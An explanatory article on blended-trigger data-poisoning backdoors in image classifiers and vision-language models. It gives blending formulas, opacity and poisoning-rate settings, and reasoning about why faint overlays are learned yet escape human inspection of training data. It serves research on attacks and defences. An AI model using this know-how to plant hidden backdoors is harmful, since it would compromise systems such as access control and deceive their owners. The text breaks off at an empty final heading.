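# Blended-trigger backdoor attacks on image classifiers: how faint overlays are made, learned and missed by inspection

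## What a blended-trigger backdoor is

A blended-trigger backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. The attacker blends a second picture, faint and semi-transparent, into a small number of the training images and gives those images a label of the attacker's choice. The trained classifier sorts ordinary pictures about as accurately as one without the backdoor, but it assigns the attacker's label to new pictures that contain the same overlay, whatever else they show. Chen, Liu and colleagues at UC Berkeley introduced the method in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), and it is still a standard test case. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) uses it as its example of a trigger, and Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues include it among the ten attacks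 they compare in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026).

### How a classifier learns

Suppose an office door has a camera and a classifier that recognises employees' faces. Each employee is one class. To build the classifier, the company collects photographs of its staff, and someone labels each one with a name. The classifier is a neural network, which uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every employee from an image's pixel values. The door unlocks if the employee with the highest probability is allowed to enter.

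Training is the search for good weights. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write it as

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right)$$

where $x_i$ is one of $S$ training pictures, $z_i$ is its label, $F_\Theta(x_i)$ is the network's output under the weights $\Theta$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the output departs from the label. An algorithm goes through the pictures many times and nudges the weights so that the sum falls. (Finding the exact minimum is too hard in practice, so the usual algorithms settle for a good approximation.) Afterwards the company tries the network on photographs that it kept out of training, and the share of right answers is the accuracy.

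The training loss adds up errors without distinguishing true labels from false ones, so a photograph of the receptionist labeled with the finance director's name counts the same as any other. The accuracy check covers only the kinds of picture the company thought to set aside for testing.

### Sabotage and backdoors

An attacker who can add or alter training pictures can therefore change the network without direct access to it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this data poisoning and sorts it by the attacker's aim. In availability poisoning, the attacker wants the model to perform badly overall. In an early case, researchers wrote "spam" messages full of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on them flagged more legitimate mail as spam.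 Such sabotage is usually easy to detect because the ordinary measures of performance drop.

Limiting the errors to one class does not hide them either. Gu and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker who controlled a tenth of the training data made the model misclassify one chosen class 99% of the time. They note that an ordinary validation set would have exposed the problem.

A backdoor escapes this check because the model errs only when a certain pattern is in the picture. Only the attacker knows the pattern, and no picture in the company's test set contains it. Chen and colleagues compare it with a backdoor in ordinary software, where a secret password lets the attacker in while the program behaves normally for everybody else. However, the attacker must also put the pattern into the input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature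 that need control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

Suppose an attacker wants a company's face-recognition door lock to identify them as the finance director. The director's name is the target label. The attacker picks a trigger pattern (written $k$ in formulas), which may be a cartoon, a photograph or plain noise, blends it faintly into some photographs of faces, and labels these poisoned images with the director's name. If the company trains the lock on 10,000 photographs and 50 of them carry the pattern, the poisoning rate is 0.5%. A triggered image is a picture with the pattern that is shown to the lock after training. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the lock identifies as the director, so 950 out of 1,000 is 95%. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary photographs, without the pattern, that the lock identifies correctly.

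Neither attack success rate nor clean accuracy is very informative alone. A broken lock that identifies everyone as the director has an attack success rate of 100%, but it is useless to the attacker because the company will replace it. Tajalli and colleagues describe the pair as the common measure of backdoors, but argue that it leaves out how well hidden the attack is. They use the word "footprint" for any measurable difference that an attack leaves in the images, the model's internal features or its weights.

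Chen and colleagues used a stricter standard than the basic definition of success. They counted a triggered image only if the model gave the target label a probability above 0.85, because a security system would reject an uncertain match. They also tested wrong keys, meaning patterns other than the secret one, which should not activate the backdoor. None did in their tests.

A poisoning rate that is tiny across the whole dataset can be large within the target label. The Berkeley group worked with around 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people, so the 115 poisoned images used in several of its tests were roughly 0.02% of the total. But all 115 went to a single label, and the average person had only about 470 photographs, so the poisoned images would make up about a fifth of the pictures under that label. The researchers dropped everyone with fewer than 100 images, and for a person just above that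 cutoff, the poisoned images would be the majority.

### What the attacker of 2017 knows and can do

A threat model describes what the attacker knows and can do. Earlier work on poisoning mostly gave the attacker more knowledge or power, assuming that they knew the model's design, had access to the training data, or could supply a large part of it, such as 20%. Chen and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the network's design nor its weights and has seen none of the company's training pictures. This attacker can only add images to the training set, preferably between a handful and a few dozen, and the finished model has to keep its normal accuracy.

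The attacker in the paper is an insider. Companies commonly employ an in-house team to label their data, and one dishonest member of that team, or an intruder with the same access, would be enough to carry out the attack. In the paper's example, which is similar to the lock above, a building uses face recognition instead of badges, and the attacker wants the rights of an employee with access to most rooms.

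They call these the weakest assumptions in the poisoning literature. That seems fair for knowledge of the model, but the attacker can still choose the labels, which is a considerable power that not everyone who contributes pictures has. Vassilev and colleagues treat limits on label control as a separate condition, and later researchers designed clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned image keeps its true label, to meet that condition.

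In the experiments, the attacker was also only partly ignorant of the data. Chen and colleagues split one collection of video frames into three separate parts for training, making poisoned images and testing. The simulated attacker therefore had no training pictures, but did have pictures of the same kind, quite possibly of the same people. Vassilev and colleagues class access to data with the same distribution as the training set as a typical assumption of "gray-box" attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge.

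Chen and colleagues wanted a trigger that people going through the training data would not notice, because an insider's poisoned pictures sit in the same folder as everyone else's. A conspicuous pattern might lead someone to delete the picture, and anyone who spots the pattern can use it themselves. They therefore overlaid the pattern on the photograph, making each pixel a weighted average of the two. The pattern's weight is its opacity. They tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise as patterns. The attacker can keep the opacity low in the training pictures, where people may look, and raise it in the images used to trigger the backdoor. In one setting, this combination reached a success rate above 97% with 115 poisoned images.

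A full overlay would be hard to use against the door lock, because it covers the entire picture and a person standing in front of a camera cannot produce that effect. The attacker would have to alter the image after the camera took it, so the full overlay is a more plausible threat where pictures arrive as files. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. For cameras, they tested a variant in which the trigger pattern is a pair of glasses, blended faintly into the training pictures and later worn by the attacker as a real pair. They found that to make real glasses work, they had to poison the training set with actual photographs of people wearing them as well as edited images, which is more work for the attacker.

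### The visible patch

Gu and colleagues' better-known backdoor from the same year instead used a patch trigger, a small opaque mark that replaces the pixels beneath it. On images of handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small group of them in the bottom right corner. On photographs of American traffic signs, it was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The three networks trained on the stickered signs classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

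Anyone who opened those training pictures would see the sticker. This hardly matters in the main scenario of Gu and colleagues, where the attacker is an outside firm that a customer hires to train the network. The firm can add any pictures it likes, change the settings of the training algorithm, or even write the weights by hand. The customer sets the network's design, receives the weights, and checks the accuracy on its own pictures, but never receives the poisoned images. A faint overlay is useful when the attacker instead controls only a few training pictures and honest colleagues may look at them.

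*Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the companion to a large benchmark of attacks and defences, presents the blended trigger as a less visible extension of the patch. This accurately describes how the two triggers differ but slightly oversimplifies the history, since the Berkeley group regarded the patch work as concurrent with its own.

### Who could add a picture

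Many large collections of training images are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users have to download the pictures from the original sites. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes how, when a site's owner lets the domain lapse, a stranger can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. For many popular collections, enough domains had expired to give a buyer control of a modest fraction of the images. The buyer can't change the captions or labels, because they are stored in the list.

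A company can also acquire a backdoor without any poisoned pictures in its own training data, by starting from a network that somebody else trained. Gu and colleagues took their poisoned network for American signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish ones. The retrained network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs but 61.6% when the trigger, a sticker, was present. A clean network retrained the same way dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

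Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning attacks difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The documented cases they list are Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, and an incident at the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them, and none was an image classifier.

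### The pictures and networks in the experiments

The evidence on blended triggers comes from a few image datasets. The Berkeley group used still frames from YouTube Faces, which has 3,425 videos of 1,595 people. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of pictures in a hundred classes. Tiny-ImageNet has pictures of animals and objects, each 64 pixels square, in 200 classes. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has more than 50,000 pictures of road signs in 43 classes. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labelled for attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses.

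DeepID is a face-recognition network of nine layers, which Chen and colleagues trained from scratch. They also used VGG-Face, a 38-layer network that its makers had already trained on 2.6 million pictures of 2,622 celebrities. Chen and colleagues retrained only its last layer, to imitate a defender with a large supply of clean data. ResNet-18 is a general-purpose network of 18 layers, which Tajalli and colleagues use for their main comparison. All three are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. ViT, the vision transformer, instead cuts the picture into squares and computes how each square relates to the others. Tajalli and colleagues ran a small version of it to test whether findings from convolutional networks also apply to it.

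## How the overlay is mixed into an image

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers from 0 to 255 for the amounts of red, green and blue. The face pictures in the Berkeley experiments were 47 by 55 pixels for DeepID and 224 by 224 for VGG-Face. To blend in a trigger pattern, the attacker averages the original picture, number by number, with a picture of the pattern at the same size.

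### The blending formula

Chen and colleagues define the blend as

$$x' = \alpha k + (1 - \alpha)x$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $k$ is the trigger pattern, $x'$ is the mixed picture and $\alpha$ is the opacity, a number between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0$ the original comes through untouched, and at $\alpha = 1$ only the pattern remains. The same $\alpha$ applies to every pixel. Video editors use this sum to fade one shot into the next, and a faint overlay is such a fade stopped near its beginning.

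Suppose a pixel has the value 120 and the overlay pattern has the value 220 at the same position. At an opacity of 0.1, the result is 0.1 × 220 + 0.9 × 120 = 22 + 108 = 130. At 0.02, the result is 4.4 + 117.6 = 122.

Subtracting the original from both sides gives the change:

$$x' - x = \alpha(k - x)$$

Each pixel therefore moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the pattern. Where the picture and the pattern have the same value, the pixel doesn't change at any opacity. At an opacity of 0.1, a pattern value of 220 brightens a pixel of 120 to 130 but darkens a pixel of 240 to 238. The gap between $k$ and $x$ can't exceed 255, so no pixel moves by more than $255\alpha$ levels, and it moves that far only where one value is 0 and the other is 255.

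Blending also reduces the photograph's contrast. If two pixels have the values 100 and 200 and the pattern has the same value over both, their difference shrinks from 100 to $100(1-\alpha)$, which is 80 at an opacity of 0.2. The attacker in effect multiplies every pixel value in the photograph by $1-\alpha$, then adds the scaled pattern $\alpha k$, which is identical in every poisoned image.

The table shows this calculation for the opacities that Chen and colleagues used in poisoned or triggered images. The last row is the pattern alone, which they also fed to the trained models.

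| Opacity α | Pixel of 120 under a pattern value of 220 | Largest possible change, in levels | Contrast left in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 122 | 5.1 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 125 | 12.75 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 130 | 25.5 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 140 | 51 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 170 | 127.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 220 | 255 | 0% |

### What rounding erases

Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so saving the blended image means rounding its values. This hardly matters at high opacities. At an opacity of 0.02, however, the blend changes a value by less than half a level wherever the picture and the pattern differ by fewer than 25 levels, and rounding removes the change.

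At an opacity of 0.02, an image pixel with a value of 120 stays at 120 after rounding if the pattern value is between 96 and 144. The 256 possible pattern values produce only six results, from 118 to 123. If the pattern is random noise, about a fifth of the pixels that start at 120 keep that value. Below an opacity of about 0.002, even a white pattern pixel over a black image pixel changes the value by less than half a level, so rounding removes the whole pattern.

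The formula does not round pixel values, so a program that blends images in memory and passes the fractional values straight to the network keeps the whole pattern. An experiment run this way gives the network a cleaner trigger than an attacker could deliver in saved files, though the difference is small except at the lowest opacities.

### A cartoon and a field of noise

Any picture can serve as the pattern, but the Hello Kitty cartoon and the random noise behave very differently when blended. For the noise, Chen and colleagues drew each pixel value uniformly at random from 0 to 255.

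A cartoon consists mostly of flat areas with clear outlines. Each flat area pulls the pixels it covers towards a single colour, so its outline can remain faintly visible after blending. In the noise image, neighbouring values are unrelated and the average is about 127.5, so blending it in adds a fine speckle and pulls the picture towards middle grey. The noise values have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of about 74 levels, which the blend reduces to about 15 at an opacity of 0.2 and 1.5 at 0.02.

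Chen and colleagues found that at an opacity of 0.2, the cartoon was plainly visible as a watermark but the noise was still hard to notice. They tested the cartoon at training opacities of 0.02 and 0.05, and the noise at 0.1 and 0.2.

The researchers generated the noise pattern once and blended it into every poisoned image. Fresh noise in each image would have left the network with no fixed pattern to learn. The same paper does use fresh noise in a different attack, where the trigger is a single photograph of a face. For that attack, the researchers made several copies of the photograph and added a random value between −5 and 5 to each pixel value, to imitate the small differences between cameras.

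### From a clean photograph to a poisoned training set

To make the poisoned images, the simulated attacker drew faces at random from the part of the collection reserved for this purpose and blended the pattern into each one at the training opacity. The attacker also picked a target label at random and gave it to all of these images. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, the resulting training set is

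$$\mathcal{D}^{\text{poison}} = \mathcal{D} \cup \{(x_i^p, y^t)\}_{i=1}^{n}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean training set, $x_i^p$ is a poisoned image, $y^t$ is the target label and $n$ is the number of poisoned images. The target person's genuine photographs stay in the set. Because the attacker drew the faces at random, the poisoned images under that label show various people with the same overlay. The defender then trains the network in the usual way.

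The researchers tried 115, 230, 577 and 1,154 poisoned images. They probably chose these counts as percentages of the images used in each pass of DeepID training. Because some people in the collection had far more photographs than others, each pass used 90 pictures from each of the 1,283 people, or 115,470 in all. The four counts are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of that total, rounded down.

To use the backdoor, the attacker blends the same pattern into a new picture with the same formula, but can choose a different opacity from the one used in training. BackdoorBench's *attack.Blended*, the documentation for the benchmark's version, lists separate opacities for training and testing. The other main settings are the trigger picture, the poisoning rate and the target class. The benchmark builds this attack on its patch-trigger module because the two attacks share most of their steps.

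### Confining the overlay to a pair of glasses

The overlay does not have to cover the whole picture. For a pattern such as a pair of glasses, Chen and colleagues mark the pixels around the glasses as transparent and call this set of pixels $R(k)$. They then blend only the remaining pixels:

$$x'_{i,j} = \begin{cases} \alpha k_{i,j} + (1-\alpha)x_{i,j} & \text{where the pattern covers the pixel} \\ x_{i,j} & \text{where the pixel lies in } R(k) \end{cases}$$

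Here $i$ and $j$ give the position of a pixel, and $x_{i,j}$ and $k_{i,j}$ each stand for its three colour values. The researchers call this method Blended Accessory Injection. If a dark glasses frame with value 20 lies over skin with value 120, the result is 100 at opacity 0.2 and 20 at opacity 1. Pixels outside the glasses keep their value and contrast.

The full-image blend is the special case of this formula in which the pattern has no transparent pixels, so $R(k)$ is empty and the first line applies to the whole picture. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the other special case, an opaque accessory, because the first line reduces to $k_{i,j}$ and the glasses replace the pixels beneath them. The formula also covers the patch trigger of Gu and colleagues, because an opaque sticker is a pattern that is transparent everywhere except in one small area.

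Chen and colleagues found pictures of black-framed reading glasses and purple sunglasses on the internet and pasted them onto faces in several sizes. The sunglasses cover more of the face, so they alter more pixels at the same opacity. They used an opacity of 0.2 in the poisoned images and 1 in the triggered ones.

This version suits a camera because its opacity in use is 1. A solid object hides whatever is behind it and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, as the masked formula does at $\alpha = 1$. A full-image blend at 0.2 would require every part of the scene, including the wall behind the attacker, to keep 80% of its brightness and take on 20% of the matching point in the pattern. A printed film over the lens would not achieve this because it would be out of focus, and it would also affect everyone else at the door.

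Real glasses still differ from pasted ones because they turn with the head and catch the light. Chen and colleagues asked five friends to wear a pair of red-framed reading glasses and a pair of black sunglasses, and took 50 photographs, showing each person in each pair from five angles. At some angles, little more than the side of the glasses was visible. For each pair, the researchers trained the network on four people's 20 photographs and up to 180 digitally edited faces. They kept the fifth person's five photographs for testing, so that person's face never appeared in the training set.

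### Signals added to the image

Other researchers kept the idea of a faint overlay but changed how they combine it with the picture. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, add a signal without dimming the photograph first:

$$x' = x + v, \qquad v(i,j) = \Delta \sin\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right)$$

Here $i$ is the row, $j$ the column, $m$ the number of columns, $f$ the number of waves across the picture, and $\Delta$ the strength of the signal in levels. The value depends only on the column, so the signal forms vertical stripes, the same in all three colour channels. Barni and colleagues used six waves with a strength of 20 on traffic-sign images 32 pixels wide, so a pixel with a value of 120 becomes 100 in the fourth column and 140 in the twelfth. Other researchers usually call this attack SIG.

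In a blend, the change to a pixel depends on its original value, whereas this signal shifts a pixel by the same amount whatever its value, which preserves the original image's contrast. The exception is near the ends of the scale, where adding the signal can produce an invalid value. For example, adding 20 to a pixel of 250 gives 270, which has to be cut back to 255. A blend avoids this because a weighted average of two valid values is always valid.

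Barni and colleagues chose a different signal for handwritten digits, a ramp that rises steadily from almost nothing at the left edge to $\Delta$ at the right. Digits sit on a nearly uniform dark background, where a slow change in brightness is hard for a person to see but easy for a network to detect. The network had trouble detecting the ramp on the busy surface of a traffic sign, so the researchers switched to stripes. SIG is a clean-label attack, so the attacker adds the signal only to training pictures that already belong to the target class. In the SIG paper, $\alpha$ is the fraction of the target class that the attacker alters, not the overlay's opacity.

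Barni and colleagues describe the stripes on traffic signs as almost invisible, but Wang, Yao and colleagues say in *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* that people can generally detect the wave pattern. Wang and colleagues build their overlay from much finer waves and place it in the picture's colour information, because human eyes are less sensitive to colour than to brightness. The method separates brightness from colour and divides the picture into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. It then uses a standard transform to express each block as a sum of wave patterns, strengthens one medium-frequency and one high-frequency wave by a fixed amount, and converts the result back to pixels. They say this change corresponds to a fixed pixel pattern, so the attacker can compute it once and superimpose it on any picture. In that respect the method resembles SIG, but its signal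 is less noticeable.

### Translucent patches and computed patterns

An attacker can also make a patch trigger fainter by lowering its opacity, which in the masked formula means using a small square with $\alpha$ below 1. An opaque white square changes a pixel value of 120 to 255, while the same square at an opacity of 0.2 changes it to 147. Some of the photograph then shows through, but the patch still has a visible edge and a fixed position.

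Gong, Chen and colleagues, in *ATTEQ-NN*, a paper from 2022, let a computer choose both the place and the pattern. Their attacker, like that of Gu and colleagues, trains the network for a customer. The mixed picture is

$$x' = x \otimes (1 - M) + \delta \otimes M$$

where $\delta$ is the pattern, $M$ is a mask with the value 1 at the trigger pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\otimes$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. To place the mask, the attacker runs clean pictures of the target class through a separate network that estimates how much each pixel contributes to the classification. The attacker takes the most typical of the resulting maps and selects the pixels with the highest weights. On CIFAR-10, the default was 16 pixels out of 1,024, and they did not have to be next to each other.

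The attacker then computes the pattern. The method picks one neuron that pictures of the target class often activate, and adjusts the colours of the trigger pixels until they activate it strongly. After that, it alternates between improving the pattern and retraining the network, so each adapts to the other. A term based on SSIM, a score of how similar two images are in structure, is supposed to keep the pattern inconspicuous. (As printed, the formula adds this score to a sum that the attacker minimises, which would reward dissimilar images, so it presumably needs a minus sign.)

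Finally, the attacker makes the pattern partly transparent. Gong and colleagues report transparency rather than opacity, so a value of 0 means a completely opaque trigger. Their default transparency was 0.4 for 32 by 32 pixel images and 0.7 for 224 by 224 pixel images, or opacities of 0.6 and 0.3. These opacities are higher than those in the 2017 poisoned images, but they apply to only a few pixels instead of the whole image.

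### A patch that adapts to its background

In *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) adjust the trigger patch to each picture. They attack vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text, and the trigger makes the model refuse to answer. The patch is a 56-by-56-pixel square near the bottom right corner.

The base of the patch is an equal mix of a fixed light grey (value 205) and the average colour of the area it will cover, which halves the shift in brightness compared with using the plain grey. For example, if the area averages 105, the base is 155, and blending it in at an opacity of 0.7 raises the average to 140 instead of 175.

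On top of this base, Fu and colleagues add a noise texture that is the same in every picture. They generate a tile of 28 by 28 random values, shift them to average zero, and repeat the tile to fill the square. The texture's strength depends on how busy the picture is, which they measure by the average difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels. The texture is weaker and has blurred edges in smooth pictures, while in busy ones it is stronger, keeps its sharp edges, and is concentrated where the covered area already has the most detail.

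Fu and colleagues' settings suggest that their texture is less subtle than they say. They multiply noise with a standard deviation of about 73 levels by 0.8 and blend it in at 0.7. In a smooth picture, this leaves a standard deviation of about 41 levels inside the blurred edges, or slightly less if some values hit the ends of the scale. That is nearly three times the speckle from the 2017 noise pattern at an opacity of 0.2. The small area and matched colour therefore do more to conceal the texture than faintness does.

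In another experiment in the same paper, Fu and colleagues used the original method of Chen and colleagues. They blended one fixed noise pattern into the whole image at an opacity of 0.05, so no pixel changed by more than 13 levels.

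## Why a network learns a pattern that is barely visible

At an opacity of 0.02, the overlay changes each pixel by at most about 5 levels out of 255, so it is barely visible to a person checking the training images one at a time. Training, however, combines small effects across many pixels and images. A blended trigger adds the same faint pattern to thousands of pixels in every poisoned image, always with the same label, so its effects add up while the varied content of the photographs largely cancels out.

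### Adding up small changes

A very simple detector is enough to show the effect. (The calculation is an illustration and comes from none of the papers discussed here.) The detector takes the trigger pattern, subtracts the pattern's average value $\bar{k}$, multiplies the result by the picture, pixel value by pixel value, and sums the products:

$$T(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (k_i - \bar{k})\, z_i$$

Here $z$ is the picture under test and $d$ is the number of pixel values in it, counting each colour separately. Putting a blended image into this sum gives

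$$T(x') = \alpha d \sigma_k^2 + (1-\alpha)\,T(x)$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread (standard deviation) of the pattern's values. The first term comes from the trigger and is the same for every photograph. The second is the score of the photograph itself, which acts as background noise. If the photograph's pixels are independent of each other, with a common average and a spread of $\sigma_x$, positive and negative products mostly cancel and $T(x)$ varies around zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma_k\sigma_x$. Dividing the trigger's term by this figure gives

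$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \approx \alpha\sqrt{d}\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_x}$$

The trigger's contribution grows with the number of pixel values, but the noise grows only with its square root.

The random-noise pattern has a spread of about 74 levels, and 63 is a reasonable figure for CIFAR-10 photographs. At an opacity of 0.1, the ratio for a single pixel value is about 0.12, too low to be useful. But a 32-by-32 colour picture has 3,072 values, and the ratio over all of them is about 6.5. If the scores follow a bell curve and the detector's threshold is halfway between the two averages, the detector misclassifies about one picture in 1,700. At an opacity of 0.02, the ratio over all the values is only 1.3, and the detector misclassifies about one picture in four.

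| Picture size (colour) | Pixel values | Ratio at α = 0.02 | Ratio at α = 0.03 | Ratio at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 26 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 9.1 | 13.7 | 46 |

Rounding to whole levels hardly affects these figures, even at an opacity of 0.02. It erases the change at some pixels but enlarges it at others, so the sum stays nearly the same.

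### How training finds the pattern

Unlike the detector above, which is given the pattern, a network has to find it using the labels. A linear classifier scores each class with a single weighted sum of the pixels. If all its weights start at zero and the classes are about equally large, the first training step moves the target label's weights in proportion to the difference between the average image under that label and the average of all images. Anything that poisoned images have in common shows up in that difference.

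Averaging brings out a pattern that is invisible in any single picture. Averaging 2,500 poisoned images shrinks the random variation of the photographs by a factor of 50, from 63 levels to about 1.3. The noise pattern at an opacity of 0.03 keeps its full spread of 2.2 levels because it is identical in every image. Even with 115 images, the smallest number Chen and colleagues used, the variation falls to about 5.9 levels, below the pattern's 7.4 levels at an opacity of 0.1. The genuine pictures under the target label weaken the pattern in the average but don't remove it.

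Ordinary features vary more from image to image than the trigger does. A cat may face left or right, fill the frame or sit in a corner, so the pixels that indicate a cat in one photograph may not in another.

Real photographs and networks differ from this model. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so they are not independent. A convolutional network's small filters do not weight every pixel separately, and the network then pools neighbouring results, which can blur fine detail. Many training programs also crop and mirror pictures at random, so the pattern does not always fall on the same pixels. The ratio therefore does not predict an attack's success rate, but it suggests that the same opacity should work better on larger pictures.

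### Does picture size matter?

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, trained classifiers on poisoned pictures at nine opacities from 0.01 to 0.3. With the Hello Kitty cartoon at 0.03 in both training and testing, the attack succeeded on 12.19% of triggered images in CIFAR-10, barely above the 10% expected by chance. On CelebA, with pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, it succeeded on 99.36%. A failed attack on CelebA scores about 29%, presumably because the model gives the target label to that many pictures anyway. For a pattern with the spread of the random noise, the formula gives a ratio of 2.0 for CIFAR-10 and 7.8 for CelebA, so the higher success rate on CelebA is in the expected direction.

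However, the two experiments differ in more than picture size. Lin and colleagues poisoned 10% of the 162,770 training pictures in CelebA (about 16,300) but only 5% of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 (2,500). They also sorted the CelebA faces into eight classes, based on whether the person smiles, has a slightly open mouth or wears heavy make-up, while CIFAR-10 has ten classes. Shrinking the CelebA pictures and keeping everything else fixed would be a fairer test.

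Their results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, show that image size cannot be the whole explanation. Each 28-by-28 grey image has only 784 values, about a quarter as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and the formula gives a ratio below 1 at an opacity of 0.03. Yet the attack using the cartoon at that opacity succeeded on 82.52% of triggered images, with the same 5% poisoning rate and ten classes, though with a simpler network.

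The likely reason is the digits' black background. The pixels near the edge are black in almost every ordinary picture, and a white part of the cartoon at an opacity of 0.03 raises them from 0 to only about 8. A network can rely on this small change and ignore the middle of the picture, where pixels vary more from digit to digit. The simple detector weights the pixels without regard to how much each varies.

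### Directions in which ordinary pictures hardly vary

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point more generally. It treats an image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and the trigger as a fixed vector $\eta$ added to that point. The attacker adds $\eta$ to a randomly chosen share $\rho$ of the training points and gives them all the target label. The attack counts as successful if the model's errors on clean and triggered inputs are both of the same order as the error of an honestly trained model on clean inputs.

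For a simple loss such as the absolute difference between the predicted and true probabilities, and a trigger that is long enough for its direction, they prove that

$$R_{\text{trig}} \le \frac{1}{\rho}\left(R_{\text{mix}} + C h\right), \qquad R_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{1}{1-\rho}\left(R_{\text{mix}} + C h\right)$$

Here $R_{\text{trig}}$ and $R_{\text{clean}}$ are the model's average errors on triggered and clean inputs, $R_{\text{mix}}$ is its error on new data with the same mixture as the poisoned training set, and $C$ is a constant. The quantity $h$ measures overlap and is the larger of the two classes' probabilities that a clean picture lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction.

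More training data usually reduces $R_{\text{mix}}$ but doesn't change the overlap $h$, which depends only on the trigger and the clean pictures. The overlap is smaller when the trigger is longer or points in a direction in which clean pictures vary little. If the clean pictures in each class follow a bell curve in every direction, the best trigger of a given length points in the direction of least variation. If they don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger along it succeeds however short it is.

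Wang and colleagues offer this last result as an explanation of invisible triggers, arguing that real images often occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. The argument fits the black margins of MNIST well. It is an idealisation for photographs, because they vary at least slightly almost everywhere, and rounding limits how faint an overlay can be in a saved file.

The bounds are also of little use at very small poisoning rates. Chen and colleagues' smallest attacks used a rate of 0.02%, which makes the factor $1/\rho$ about 5,000, so the first bound guarantees almost nothing unless both terms in the bracket are tiny. Wang and colleagues leave open how low the rate can go, and suggest that the answer depends on the data and the learning algorithm.

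One test of the theory used simulated points in two dimensions, with 100 training points and a poisoning rate of 20%. The two classes lay side by side and varied less vertically than horizontally. Over 20 repetitions, the error on triggered points was lowest when the trigger was vertical, which was both at right angles to the line joining the classes and the direction of least variation. An experiment with real images used a patch in the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures. Raising the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30 increased the attack's success rate from 87% to 99%, which supports the claim about the trigger's length but does not test the effect of its direction.

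In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart and tried triggers along different directions of variation in the photographs. The attack worked best along the directions in which the photographs varied least. Each trigger was a pattern over the whole picture, so it resembled a blended overlay more closely than a corner patch does.

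### Why a strong training trigger can be worse

Flynn and colleagues also address a question that the simple detector cannot, namely how training decides how much weight to give the pattern. Their theory covers linear models in which the number of pixel values is comparable to the number of training pictures. For the squared loss, if $s$ is the strength of the trigger in training, the weight that the model gives to the trigger's direction is approximately

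$$w(s) = \frac{As}{B + Cs^2}$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive numbers that depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the training settings. The weight rises at first, peaks at $s = \sqrt{B/C}$, and then declines.

The decline happens because training stops increasing the weight on the trigger once the model classifies the poisoned images by a comfortable margin. Suppose a model needs to add 1 to the target label's score to get them right. With a trigger of strength 2, a weight of 0.5 is enough, but with a trigger of strength 0.5, the weight has to be 2. If the attacker later tests both models with the trigger at strength 1, the first adds only 0.5 to the score and the second adds 2. At very low strengths, however, the model learns little about the trigger because the poisoned images are too hard to tell from clean ones.

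Wang and colleagues found that longer triggers work better, but they lengthened the trigger in both training and testing. Flynn and colleagues changed only the training strength and held the test strength fixed, so the two findings need not conflict. They saw the same rise and fall in ResNet-18, averaged over 25 runs with 5% of the pictures poisoned, although the trigger was a patch of 2 by 2 pixels. In their squared-loss formula, the best training strength falls as the share of poisoned images rises, so an attacker with more poisoned images can use a fainter trigger in each.

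### Room for two tasks

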